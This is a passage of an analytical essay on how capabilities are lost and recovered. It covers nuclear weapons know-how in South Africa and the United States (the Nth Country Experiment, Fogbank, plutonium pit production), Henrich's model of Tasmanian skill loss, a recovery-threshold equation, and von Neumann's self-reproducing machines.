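South Africa may soon enrich uranium again, this time as a civil business. World Nuclear News' *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (2026) reports that the state nuclear company, Necsa, and Quantum Leap Energy have agreed to enrich uranium to between 5% and 20% at Pelindaba, for a new generation of reactors. Quantum Leap's parent company traces its origins to the enrichment programme of the 1980s. Enriching natural uranium to 20% takes roughly nine tenths of the work of enriching it to 90%, so a large enough plant would restore much of the capacity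 that De Klerk shut down.

### Why the weapons have not come back

For the first decade after dismantling its nuclear weapons, South Africa still had the uranium, the machine tools and people who knew how to use them, so a lack of means cannot explain why it did not rebuild its weapons then. A lack of means explains more now, but a determined government could train new people.

South Africa also has legal obligations under the NPT, the treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone and the treaty banning nuclear tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). Since 1993, South African law has made it a crime for any citizen to help develop nuclear weapons. But a state can leave the NPT on three months' notice, and parliament can repeal its own laws, the weakness Hobbes saw in promises to oneself. Inspections make it much harder to rebuild the weapons secretly, because the IAEA would probably notice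 quickly if someone moved the uranium. It could then alert other governments, but it has no power to take the uranium back.

South Africa has most likely not rebuilt its nuclear weapons because no government since De Klerk's has wanted them. In 1993 the ANC said that the programme had made no sense even as a deterrent and had wasted scarce resources, according to Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons*. The ANC did not try to rebuild the weapons when it took power, although that was when rebuilding would have been easiest. Treaties and inspection probably strengthen this reluctance, since a new weapons programme would put trade and diplomatic standing at risk. They would matter more if a government wanted the bomb.

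Stumpf concluded that states give up nuclear weapons when the threat that led them to build the weapons goes away, which also means that a new threat could change their minds. Abdul Samad Minty, for many years South Africa's chief nuclear diplomat, made a similar point. If some states say they need nuclear weapons for their security, he asked, what stops another from saying the same "at another time, in another situation"?

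## Losing and regaining nuclear weapons know-how

After South Africa shredded its nuclear weapons documents, its engineers still knew how to build the weapons. That knowledge will disappear when they die, unless they teach someone else first. Because the physics will still be in university libraries, many people conclude that losing the engineers' knowledge makes little difference. One group of American defence scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo.

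In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that people could at least partly undo the invention of nuclear weapons. They thought that a country that stopped designing the weapons for long enough would lose the ability to make them, even if it kept every document, and would then have to repeat much of the original invention. Since then, the United States has tried twice to restart production it had let lapse.

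### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Explicit knowledge can be put into words, diagrams, equations or computer code, so anyone can copy it. Tacit knowledge passes from one person to another through practice. For example, most adults can ride a bicycle but could not explain how, so they teach children by showing them and letting them practise.

A tacit skill is lost if its last practitioners teach nobody. Someone may recover it later, as some archaeologists believe they have done with Stone Age methods of making flint tools. But they had no instructions to follow, and they can't be sure they strike the stone as the original toolmakers did. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that relearning a lost skill is not necessarily easier than learning it the first time.

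The first atomic bomb project needed much more skill than its founders had expected. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave new recruits at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico, five lectures on what physicists already knew about making a bomb, which included all of the basic idea. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The work took more than two years and several thousand staff, many of them busy with engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

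The two researchers also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers there relied on computer programs of up to a million lines. They said the programs only approximated a real explosion, and they were pleased if a prediction of explosive power came within 25% of the test result. Knowing when to trust the program took judgement, which they had learned by working alongside older designers. A newcomer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. One designer had tried to put everything into a secret textbook and given up. The country had perhaps fifty to seventy good designers.

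Factories depended on judgement too. Specifications never covered everything, so production workers learned to fill the gaps. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, someone at a laboratory had to decide whether it mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, dealt with 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

The designers had an interest in saying all this, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and if good judgement comes from tests, there is a reason to continue them. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few designers who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have wanted to defend their programs. A more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and a government that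 would settle for a crude, heavy bomb needs less of this judgement.

### Copies that took longer than the original

If a good description were enough to build a nuclear weapon, the countries that came later should have been much faster. The table gives approximate dates from MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the 1995 article.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years | Began by copying an earlier bomb? |
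|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Unknown |

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of the bomb the Americans later dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet team decided that copying it would be safer than using its own design. When the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

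When Britain set out to build its own bomb, over twenty of its scientists had already worked at Los Alamos. They had left their papers behind, so they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. But each had seen only part of that work, and they didn't necessarily know how to make a component even when they knew what it should be like when finished. In 1944 planners had expected Britain's whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The resulting bomb was not a copy of the American one, because the British changed the design twice.

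Pakistan may have had the most direct help. American officials say that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked, and that Pakistan still took several years to master it. One official reportedly said that having a design doesn't mean you can build the bomb on the first try.

These dates are weaker evidence than they look. Every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, usually a far bigger job than designing the weapon. At one American site, 45,000 people worked on building the reactors. The Soviet Union was also recovering from a devastating war, and the British project had to compete with other government departments for skilled staff. MacKenzie accepts that nobody can tell from such a record how long the design work alone would have taken.

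The Livermore case avoids that difficulty, since the laboratory could draw on the national stock of material. It opened in 1952 with access to all the documents at Los Alamos, though the two laboratories got on badly. Its first two tests failed, the first with an explosion too weak to destroy the supporting tower, and it had no successful test until 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried new designs instead of copying old ones, so its failures are weak evidence of how hard copying is.

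Iraq is a better test of whether money can replace skill. It bought advanced equipment from Western companies and thoroughly searched the published literature, but it had no weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme. Inspectors found that a lack of skilled people had held the programme back, although an Israeli air raid on Iraq's reactor in 1981 had also delayed it.

### What uninvention would mean

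MacKenzie and Spinardi use "uninvention" to mean that if all design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for about two generations, anyone who wanted them would have to reinvent them, with the usual delays and failures, and could not just copy them from an archive. Uninvention in this sense would slow rearmament without making it impossible. If a state needed years to rebuild its arsenal, especially if it also had to produce new fissile material, inspectors and intelligence agencies would have years to notice.

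They don't think forgetting would be enough unless plutonium and enriched uranium were also controlled and governments no longer wanted the bomb. Ritchie (2023) takes a similar view in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He argues that a state makes its disarmament as irreversible as possible by dismantling the whole system behind the weapons, including the institutions and ideas that made them seem worth having, and by letting the tacit knowledge erode.

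The civil nuclear industry keeps some of the relevant skills alive, which limits how much a country can forget. A group that wanted only a crude device might also manage without most of those skills, a possibility that MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that building such a device would be alarmingly easy for anyone who obtained the material. He later co-wrote a more cautious assessment, which stressed how many kinds of expertise the job would take.

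Skills can also fade in a country that keeps its weapons. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, and older staff recalled that their younger colleagues came to trust the computer programs completely, especially once senior people had left. After the pause, a test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. American testing stopped again in 1992, so a designer who was 30 then is 64 now.

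### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory tried to find out how far a small country could get toward building a nuclear weapon without access to any secrets. Intelligence analysts had once wondered which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France tested one in 1960, they began to worry about an indefinite number of others, and called this the Nth country problem.

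The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, has collected the experiment's heavily censored records. Livermore gave the job to two physicists who had just finished their PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden, another recent PhD, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons before. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations" if it built a few. They could use only published sources, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal anything through facial expressions.

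The managers expected this to take a year. The team finished its draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and held a hypothetical test in April 1967. The team had chosen the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because the problem was more interesting. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results. Dobson and Selden didn't learn whether the design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

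This result counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Their interviewees thought that a new designer needed five or ten years under experienced colleagues, but these three beginners produced a workable design in under three years with no one to teach them. But they were unusually able. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published research.

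But nobody built anything. The experiment assumed that the country had factories and plutonium. An appendix estimated that a plant to make the plutonium would cost $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. The drawings were apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from, though the Soviet and British teams had run into most of their trouble when they tried to build from their designs.

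The team also had Livermore's experts to confirm that its design was sound. A small country would have no such experts, and would have to trust its calculations or carry out a test. Dobson and Selden thought their design was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Frank rejected the popular idea that the bomb was a secret someone could pass on in a few pieces of paper, and thought the understanding behind it was much harder to transfer.

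### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead for the Trident missiles that American submarines carry. The material's composition and exact purpose are secret. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 to 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, began refurbishing the warheads and needed more Fogbank.

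The agency listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks from the start. *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles* (Edwards, 2009) reported that the NNSA had kept few records of how Y-12 had made Fogbank, and that almost all the staff with experience of making it had retired or left. The problem delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and cost $69 million. Edwards drew on an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

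Engineers built a new facility and tried to make Fogbank from the records they had. By March 2007 they thought they had a working process, but the material had faults. They eventually traced these to one of the raw materials. In the 1980s it had contained an impurity that the finished product depended on, which modern cleaning methods removed. Once the engineers understood this, they succeeded in making Fogbank again in 2008.

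The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or taught it, and the new engineers ended up understanding the process better than its inventors had. A skilled person can usually at least demonstrate tacit knowledge, but a retired worker could have shown a newcomer every step at Y-12 and the new batch would still have failed. The process depended partly on the supply of raw material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi had quoted a warning from weapons experts that "equivalent materials are never exactly equivalent".

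Supporters of new warheads had cited the lost know-how for making Fogbank as a reason to stop refurbishing old warheads. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the anti-nuclear group NukeWatch, argues that the government only had to put some emphasis on making the material again. This is partly right, since the government did recover the knowledge, but it took about eight years in a country that still had its weapons laboratories and its old warheads.

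### Plutonium pits

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver began making pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, in the 1950s, and at its peak it made more than a thousand a year. In June 1989 the FBI raided the plant over suspected environmental crimes. Production stopped later that year and never resumed there, and much of the site is now a wildlife refuge.

Los Alamos still had a plutonium facility and experienced staff. It made about thirty pits for the stockpile between 2007 and 2011, then stopped again. The law now requires the capacity to make at least 80 a year by 2030, and the NNSA plans to make 30 of them at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) describes the plan as probably the agency's largest investment in weapons production so far and reports that it could cost $18 billion to $24 billion. Officials told Congress in 2022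 that they would miss the 2030 date.

Los Alamos finished its first pit under the new programme in October 2024. The legal targets were 10 pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the laboratory had met them, the NNSA said the answer was classified. According to Salem (2026) in *EnergySec*, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told a House committee in April 2026 that the laboratory had "just begun" production. His goals were 100 pits during the current administration and 80 a year by 2030.

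The main building at Savannah River began as a plant for turning surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, but the government cancelled that project in 2018. The Department of Energy approved full construction of the project that replaced it on 15 October 2026, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026) puts the approved cost of this one building at $23.5 billion, about the top of GAO's 2023 range for the entire programme. In February, SRS Watch's *GAO* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a new audit, put the start of operations at 2035. If that date holds, Los Alamos would have to make all 80 pits alone to meet Wright's goal.

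As of April 2026, the NNSA had no estimate of the programme's lifetime cost that met GAO's standards, though it hoped to have one in December. GAO also asked in 2020 for a single schedule covering all the plutonium work, and Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reported that the agency had still not produced it.

It is hard to say how much of this delay comes from lost knowledge. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found large overruns across the agency's construction projects, with about 80% of the excess cost coming from two uranium processing buildings. The usual causes were poor management by contractors, poor work by suppliers and more expensive equipment. Some skill does seem to be missing, because the agency is building a centre at Savannah River where workers can train without nuclear material (Defense Daily,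 *Early Equipment Delivery Advances Savannah River Pit Production Training Facility*). The agency also can't return to the working practices at Rocky Flats, because they led to an FBI investigation.

The government was also in no hurry for most of the period since 1989. It had thousands of pits in existing weapons and abandoned plans for a larger plant more than once. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) think it has little reason to hurry now. They accuse the NNSA of cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. If they are right, thirty-five years is a poor measure of how long the United States needed to recover the skill, because it was not really trying for much of that time.

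### Whether the second invention is cheaper

People have recreated weapon designs much faster than they have restored production. The Nth Country team produced a design in about three person-years using published sources, while restoring production of Fogbank took eight years, even though the warhead refurbishment programme could not go ahead without it. Los Alamos could make a few plutonium pits long before the United States could make dozens a year, which takes new buildings and many more trained workers.

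Knowing that something is possible makes parts of the work easier. The wartime Americans didn't know which approach would succeed, so they pursued several at once. Later programs could concentrate on one, as the Soviet team did. The hydrogen bomb may show the same effect. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, partly because of doubts that such a weapon would work. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, and only France was slower, at eight. But MacKenzie and Spinardi suspect that moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb depends less on tacit knowledge than building the atomic bomb does, so the later countries might have been quicker anyway.

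Knowing that something is possible saves much less in the factory. The engineers who set out to make Fogbank again knew it could be done, because Y-12 had made it for fourteen years, but they still had to discover why the old process had worked. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money. The main building at Savannah River alone will cost about two thirds as much, partly because of modern safety rules.

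Governments are also more willing to fund a nuclear weapons program when they know that an earlier one succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi find it hard to imagine that people will ever stop believing nuclear weapons are feasible, so a country that had forgotten how to make them would still know that it could be done. In the early 1950s, many people in France thought that only a superpower could build a bomb. Britain tested one in October 1952, and two years later the French government committed to building its own.

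## Tasmania's lost tools and the threshold for permanent loss

The engineers who remade Fogbank worked in a rich industrial country with its own weapons laboratories. A small society that forgets a skill has far less to rebuild it with. Some archaeologists think that Aboriginal Tasmanians lost bone tools, warm clothing and perhaps fishing after the sea cut them off from mainland Australia, and did not recover them in the thousands of years before Europeans arrived. This was not self-disablement, because nobody meant to give up a skill, but the best-known explanation includes a recovery threshold and a numerical estimate of how small a group must be before it cannot keep a skill.

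### What disappeared

The evidence here comes from Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas at the end of the last ice age began to open a strait that is now some 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans started arriving in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and rocks. Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all the same tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

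Tasmanians may never have had some of these things, but they certainly had bone tools, which they were making at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago the bone tools had disappeared. People had probably used some of them to make fitted clothes, so they may have lost warm clothing too. Southern Australians wore snug possum-skin cloaks, while Tasmanians slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased their bare skin.

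The evidence on fishing is more doubtful. Fish seem to have supplied about a fifth of the Tasmanians' meat until 5,000 years ago. Fish bones then become rarer and disappear about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians who met European sailors refused fish with disgust. But the archaeologist Everett Bassett has suggested that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich points out that the seal bones continue long after the fish bones stop, and adds that his argument would hold without the evidence on fishing.

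Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, becoming smaller and finer, and people made them from stone that came from farther away. Any explanation therefore has to account for some skills improving while others vanished. The archaeologist Rhys Jones had earlier written of a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects this view. He assumes that Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else and looks for the cause in the size of their population.

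### Henrich's model

People learn a craft by copying others who are good at it, and the copies are usually worse than the original. In Henrich's model, *N* people learn a skill such as basket weaving by trying to copy the best weaver. The difficulty of copying, α, is how far the typical learner falls short of that weaver. The spread, β, is how much the learners' results differ. Because the results differ, a learner occasionally does better than the best weaver, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies that person.

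If everyone copies the best person, average skill changes by that person's lead over the average, plus the average copying error, which is normally negative:

change in mean skill = (best skill − mean skill) + mean copying error

Henrich assumes that both the skills and the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The best of *N* people is then about β ln *N* above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. A larger group has a better best weaver for the same reason that the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. The most common copying error is −α, but the long upper tail pulls the mean error up to −α + βε, where ε is a mathematical constant of about 0.577. Adding the lead and the error gives

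change in mean skill = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Skill declines when this is negative, which happens when *N* is below exp(α/β − ε). If α/β is 8, the threshold is about 1,700 learners. If it is 9, the threshold is about 4,550. Each increase of one in α/β multiplies the threshold by about 2.7, so a skill that is slightly harder to copy needs a much larger group to sustain it. A wider spread lowers the threshold, because more varied attempts are more likely to include one that beats the original.

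Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 1,000 learners for each skill. Leaving out older people who were unlikely to learn anything new reduces this to 800. A group of 800 can sustain skills with an α/β of up to about 7.3.

Suppose the rising sea cut the pool of learners from 4,000 to 1,000. With β set to 1, a skill with an α/β of 8 would go from improving by 0.87 per generation to declining by 0.52. A simpler skill, with an α/β of 6, would keep improving, at about half the speed. This would explain why the stone tools got better while the bone tools disappeared. Because the formula uses the logarithm of *N*, a fourfold cut lowers the highest sustainable α/β only from about 8.9 to 7.5, so even a group that loses many people loses only the skills it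 was barely managing to keep.

It would also explain why lost skills did not return. A gifted Tasmanian might well have reinvented the fitted coat, but the next generation would have made worse coats, and before long nobody would have made any. Archaeologists do not see tools disappearing and coming back in Tasmania, which they would if skills had been lost through bad luck alone. The death of the only two people who knew a technique could remove it from a small group, but someone should have reinvented it sooner or later.

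Elsewhere in the Pacific, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1912 that people in the Torres Islands, whose ancestors must have come in seaworthy canoes, had only flimsy bamboo rafts. Their neighbours in the Banks Islands had also lost their canoes, but by the mid-nineteenth century people on the largest island had begun to make crude ones again. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is too thin to prove any particular theory.

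Tasmania's isolation ended when Europeans arrived. The islanders quickly adopted several European practices, including hunting with dogs. If Henrich is right, the Tasmanians could not recover the lost skills by themselves, but the loss was permanent only as long as they had nobody else to learn from.

### Whether Tasmanians lost the skills or dropped them

Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for the tasks they were used for. He thinks people probably stopped practising some skills because they had changed how they got food or what technology they used, and because learning a skill takes time they could use for something else. If so, the Tasmanians never fell below a threshold for permanent loss, because they could have made bone tools again but had no reason to. Counts of bone tools alone can't show whether people were unable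 to make them or had stopped wanting them.

Henrich's best answer is a comparison with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is colder than Tasmania and just as exposed to the sea. The people there also hunted seals and birds and gathered shellfish, but they had bows, nets, barbed harpoons, sewn capes and moccasins. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with the mainland. The anthropologist Wendell Oswalt counted the parts in the food-getting tools of 23 foraging peoples. The Tasmanians tied for the fewest with the Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. This makes the cold a less likely explanation for the simple tools, although two isolated peoples are a small sample.

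Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) raise a more damaging objection in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and shell necklaces, and performing long songs and dances, all of which are harder to learn. Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills will be lost first.

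The two sides even disagree about the boats. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the difficult things Tasmanians still made, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled while swimming beside them.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that one has to consider the whole set of skills a tool belongs to. A bow without a string is useless, so people who forget how to make bowstrings will soon stop making arrows. Likewise, Tasmanians may have stopped making bone points because they had stopped making the clothes that needed them. This is plausible, but it would mean that the difficult skill they lost was making clothes, and the evidence for that loss is mostly indirect. Henrich and colleagues leave the detailed Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and stress that little in the theory depends on this case.

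### Whether group size matters at all

Critics also doubt that everyone on an island copies its best craftsman. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, Henrich (2006) answered that he chose this assumption because it works against his conclusion. If people can copy only the best person nearby, the effective *N* is smaller and skills are easier to lose. His argument also requires that Tasmanian groups were in contact with one another, and as evidence he cites stone from a single quarry found at sites along the western and northern coasts.

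In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. Vaesen and colleagues ran simulations in which everyone copied a parent, or in which everyone copied the most common behaviour, and found no link between skill and population size. Henrich had already allowed for parents in 2004. If a share *p* of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents, his formula becomes

change in mean skill = *p*[−α + β(ε + ln *N*)]

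The skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same unless *p* is zero. The formula assumes that children lose no skill on average when they copy a parent. If they lost as much as other learners, the threshold would rise to exp((α/β − ε)/*p*), which is nearly three million people when α/β is 8 and half of all learning is from parents. A threshold that high makes losses more likely, as Henrich wanted to show, but it also makes it hard to explain how small societies learned anything difficult. Either children must copy their parents more accurately than other learners copy their models, or α/β must be lower than 8.

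Henrich and colleagues argue that people usually learn first from a parent and later from the most skilled people they can find, as when a boy learns to hunt from his father and then watches the best hunters. Field studies of several foraging peoples fit this pattern. In a larger population, a learner is more likely to meet someone good enough to be worth copying.

Comparisons between living societies give mixed results. A review by Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only two supported population size, and four others found that environmental risk was the only factor linked to complex tools. Mark Collard, who co-wrote that review, had also co-written *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), which found that among 40 groups of farmers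 and herders, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones.

Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies counted only the people in each group, whereas the model's *N* is the number of people who can learn from one another. A band of 300 that often meets its neighbours may have thousands of potential teachers. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because there is no record of who learned from whom in prehistory. The result also depends on how complexity is measured. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population mattered much less when they defined complexity by how much a thing's parts depend on one another.

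There is less disagreement about the mechanism than the exchange suggests. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) tested Henrich's model under more cautious assumptions and found that it largely held up. Vaesen and his colleagues later wrote in *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016) that they had never denied that population size can matter, but objected to archaeologists using it to explain the past. Read and Andersson go further in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution* (2018), arguing that the model needs implausibly high levels of skill to work as claimed.

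Measurements of α and β are lacking. Henrich and colleagues cite one attempt, Bell's 2015 study of women in Tonga learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. The women's skill levels matched a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates suggested that the technique could decline if the teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans had already lost the technique once, after European contact, and began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

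### Arrowheads and fishing nets

Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues at the University of Montpellier used a computer game to test the effect of group size. The 366 players, all male students, were in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They first watched demonstrations of how to draw a simple arrowhead, which earned little, and a complicated fishing net, which earned more but was easier to get wrong. In each of 15 rounds, players chose one of the two to draw, and the game scored their design by how much food it would catch. They then saw the designs and scores of everyone else in their group and could copy the designs.

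Most players started with worse tools than those demonstrated, but by the end, groups of 8 and 16 had matched or beaten the demonstration. Some groups stopped making nets, and *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) reports how many made only arrowheads in the last round. The total number of groups of each size can be calculated from the 366 players and the reported probabilities.

| Group size | Groups | Made only arrowheads at the end | Share | Expected share if players chose independently |
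|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 53% | 64% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 42% | 41% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 8% | 3% |

The last column uses Derex's estimate that a lone player would have an 80% chance of ending up with arrowheads. A group loses the net only if every member loses it. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, for two players and about 3% for sixteen.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse for their size. Derex disputes their method, and found that players in larger groups were slightly more likely to make nets, though the difference could have been chance. He accepts that the benefit may come simply from having more people. The table fits that explanation well, because a large group was much more likely to include someone who still made nets, even though its members were not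 clearly better at making them.

Having more people to copy can also hinder improvement. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which paper planes improved over successive generations when people could copy one earlier plane, but not when they could choose among two or four. The larger choice included better planes, but it may have overloaded people's memory. A large population helps only if learners can identify what is worth copying. Neither experiment tested whether a group that had lost a skill could regain it.

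### A recovery curve

In Henrich's model, the threshold is a number of people. If a skill needs 1,700 learners, a group of 800 will lose it even if its members start out as masters, while a group of 2,000 will improve at it even if its members start out doing it badly. For an agent that destroys its own capabilities, a more useful threshold is how much capability it must keep to avoid permanent loss.

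Ecologists have an equation for animals that do badly when there are too few of them, for example because they cannot find mates. It can serve as an illustration:

d*C*/d*t* = *rC*(*C*/*A* − 1)(1 − *C*/*K*)

*C* is the agent's capability, *K* is its full capability, *A* is the recovery threshold and *r* sets the speed of change. When *C* is below *A*, the first bracket is negative and capability declines. Above *A*, capability grows, speeding up at first and then slowing as it approaches *K*. The table uses invented numbers, with *K* = 100, *A* = 5 and *r* = 0.1 per year.

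| Capability left | Change per year at first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +4.8 | Recovers to 90 in about 4 years |
| 10 | +0.9 | Recovers to 90 in about 9 years |
| 6 | +0.11 | Recovers to 90 in about 21 years |
| 5 | 0 | Stays at 5 unless something disturbs it |
| 3 | −0.12 | Falls to 1 in about 18 years |

An agent that destroys 90% of its capability is nearly back to normal within a decade, but one that destroys 97% never recovers by itself. Without the threshold, the remaining 3% would grow back to 90% of the original level in about 57 years.

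A threshold exists only if an agent needs some capability to rebuild the rest. A factory that makes machine tools needs machine tools, and a school needs teachers who have been to school. Henrich notes that skills and population affect each other, which could also create a threshold. People who forget how to catch fish may feed fewer children, leaving fewer people to remember their other skills.

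Outside help can remove the threshold. With the numbers in the table, an agent below *A* never declines by more than about 0.12 a year. If outsiders add 0.13 a year, the agent recovers from any starting point, including zero. So an agent that cuts itself to 3 has disabled itself permanently only if nobody will give it that much help.

The main weakness of the illustration is that real capabilities do not fit on a single scale. Whether a company can recover from losing 97% of its assets depends on what the remaining 3% consists of. If it burned its factories but kept its engineers, it may be able to start again.

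### Machines that build machines

The mathematician John von Neumann described a similar threshold in lectures in the late 1940s, which Arthur Burks later edited as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He concluded that automata below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build ones as complex as themselves or more so. His reasoning began with the fact that a machine has to contain a full description of its product as well as the equipment to make it, so it seems that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. But animals have offspring as complex as themselves, and evolution has produced more complex ones.

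He showed how a machine above that level could work. It has a constructor that can build any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller that runs the other two, and a description of all three. The constructor follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then reproduce in the same way. If someone adds the plan of another device to the description, the offspring will include that device and be more complex than the original machine.

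If someone removes only the copier, the machine can still build others, but they have no description to work from, so they build nothing and the line ends after one generation. A small deletion can therefore take a machine below the critical level if it removes the right part, while a much larger one might leave it able to reproduce. Von Neumann never put a number on the level, and he admitted that his notion of complexity was vague. His result supports the idea of a threshold but doesn't show where one lies for a real agent.

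### Using up the easy fuel

Von Neumann let his machines draw on an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, but a civilization has to find its own materials, and it may already have used the most accessible ones. In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), the British astronomer Fred Hoyle argued that industry is "a one-shot affair". He wrote that once the coal, oil and high-grade metal ores are gone, no species, however able, could climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology.

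Early miners in Britain dug coal near the surface. When deeper mines flooded, people used coal-burning steam engines to pump the water out, and could then reach more coal. Today companies drill for oil under deep water from steel platforms that only an industrial economy can build. Survivors with eighteenth-century equipment could not reach that oil even with perfect instructions. Hoyle's survivors could therefore lack materials even if they kept all their skills, unlike the Tasmanians in Henrich's account, who lacked only the skill.

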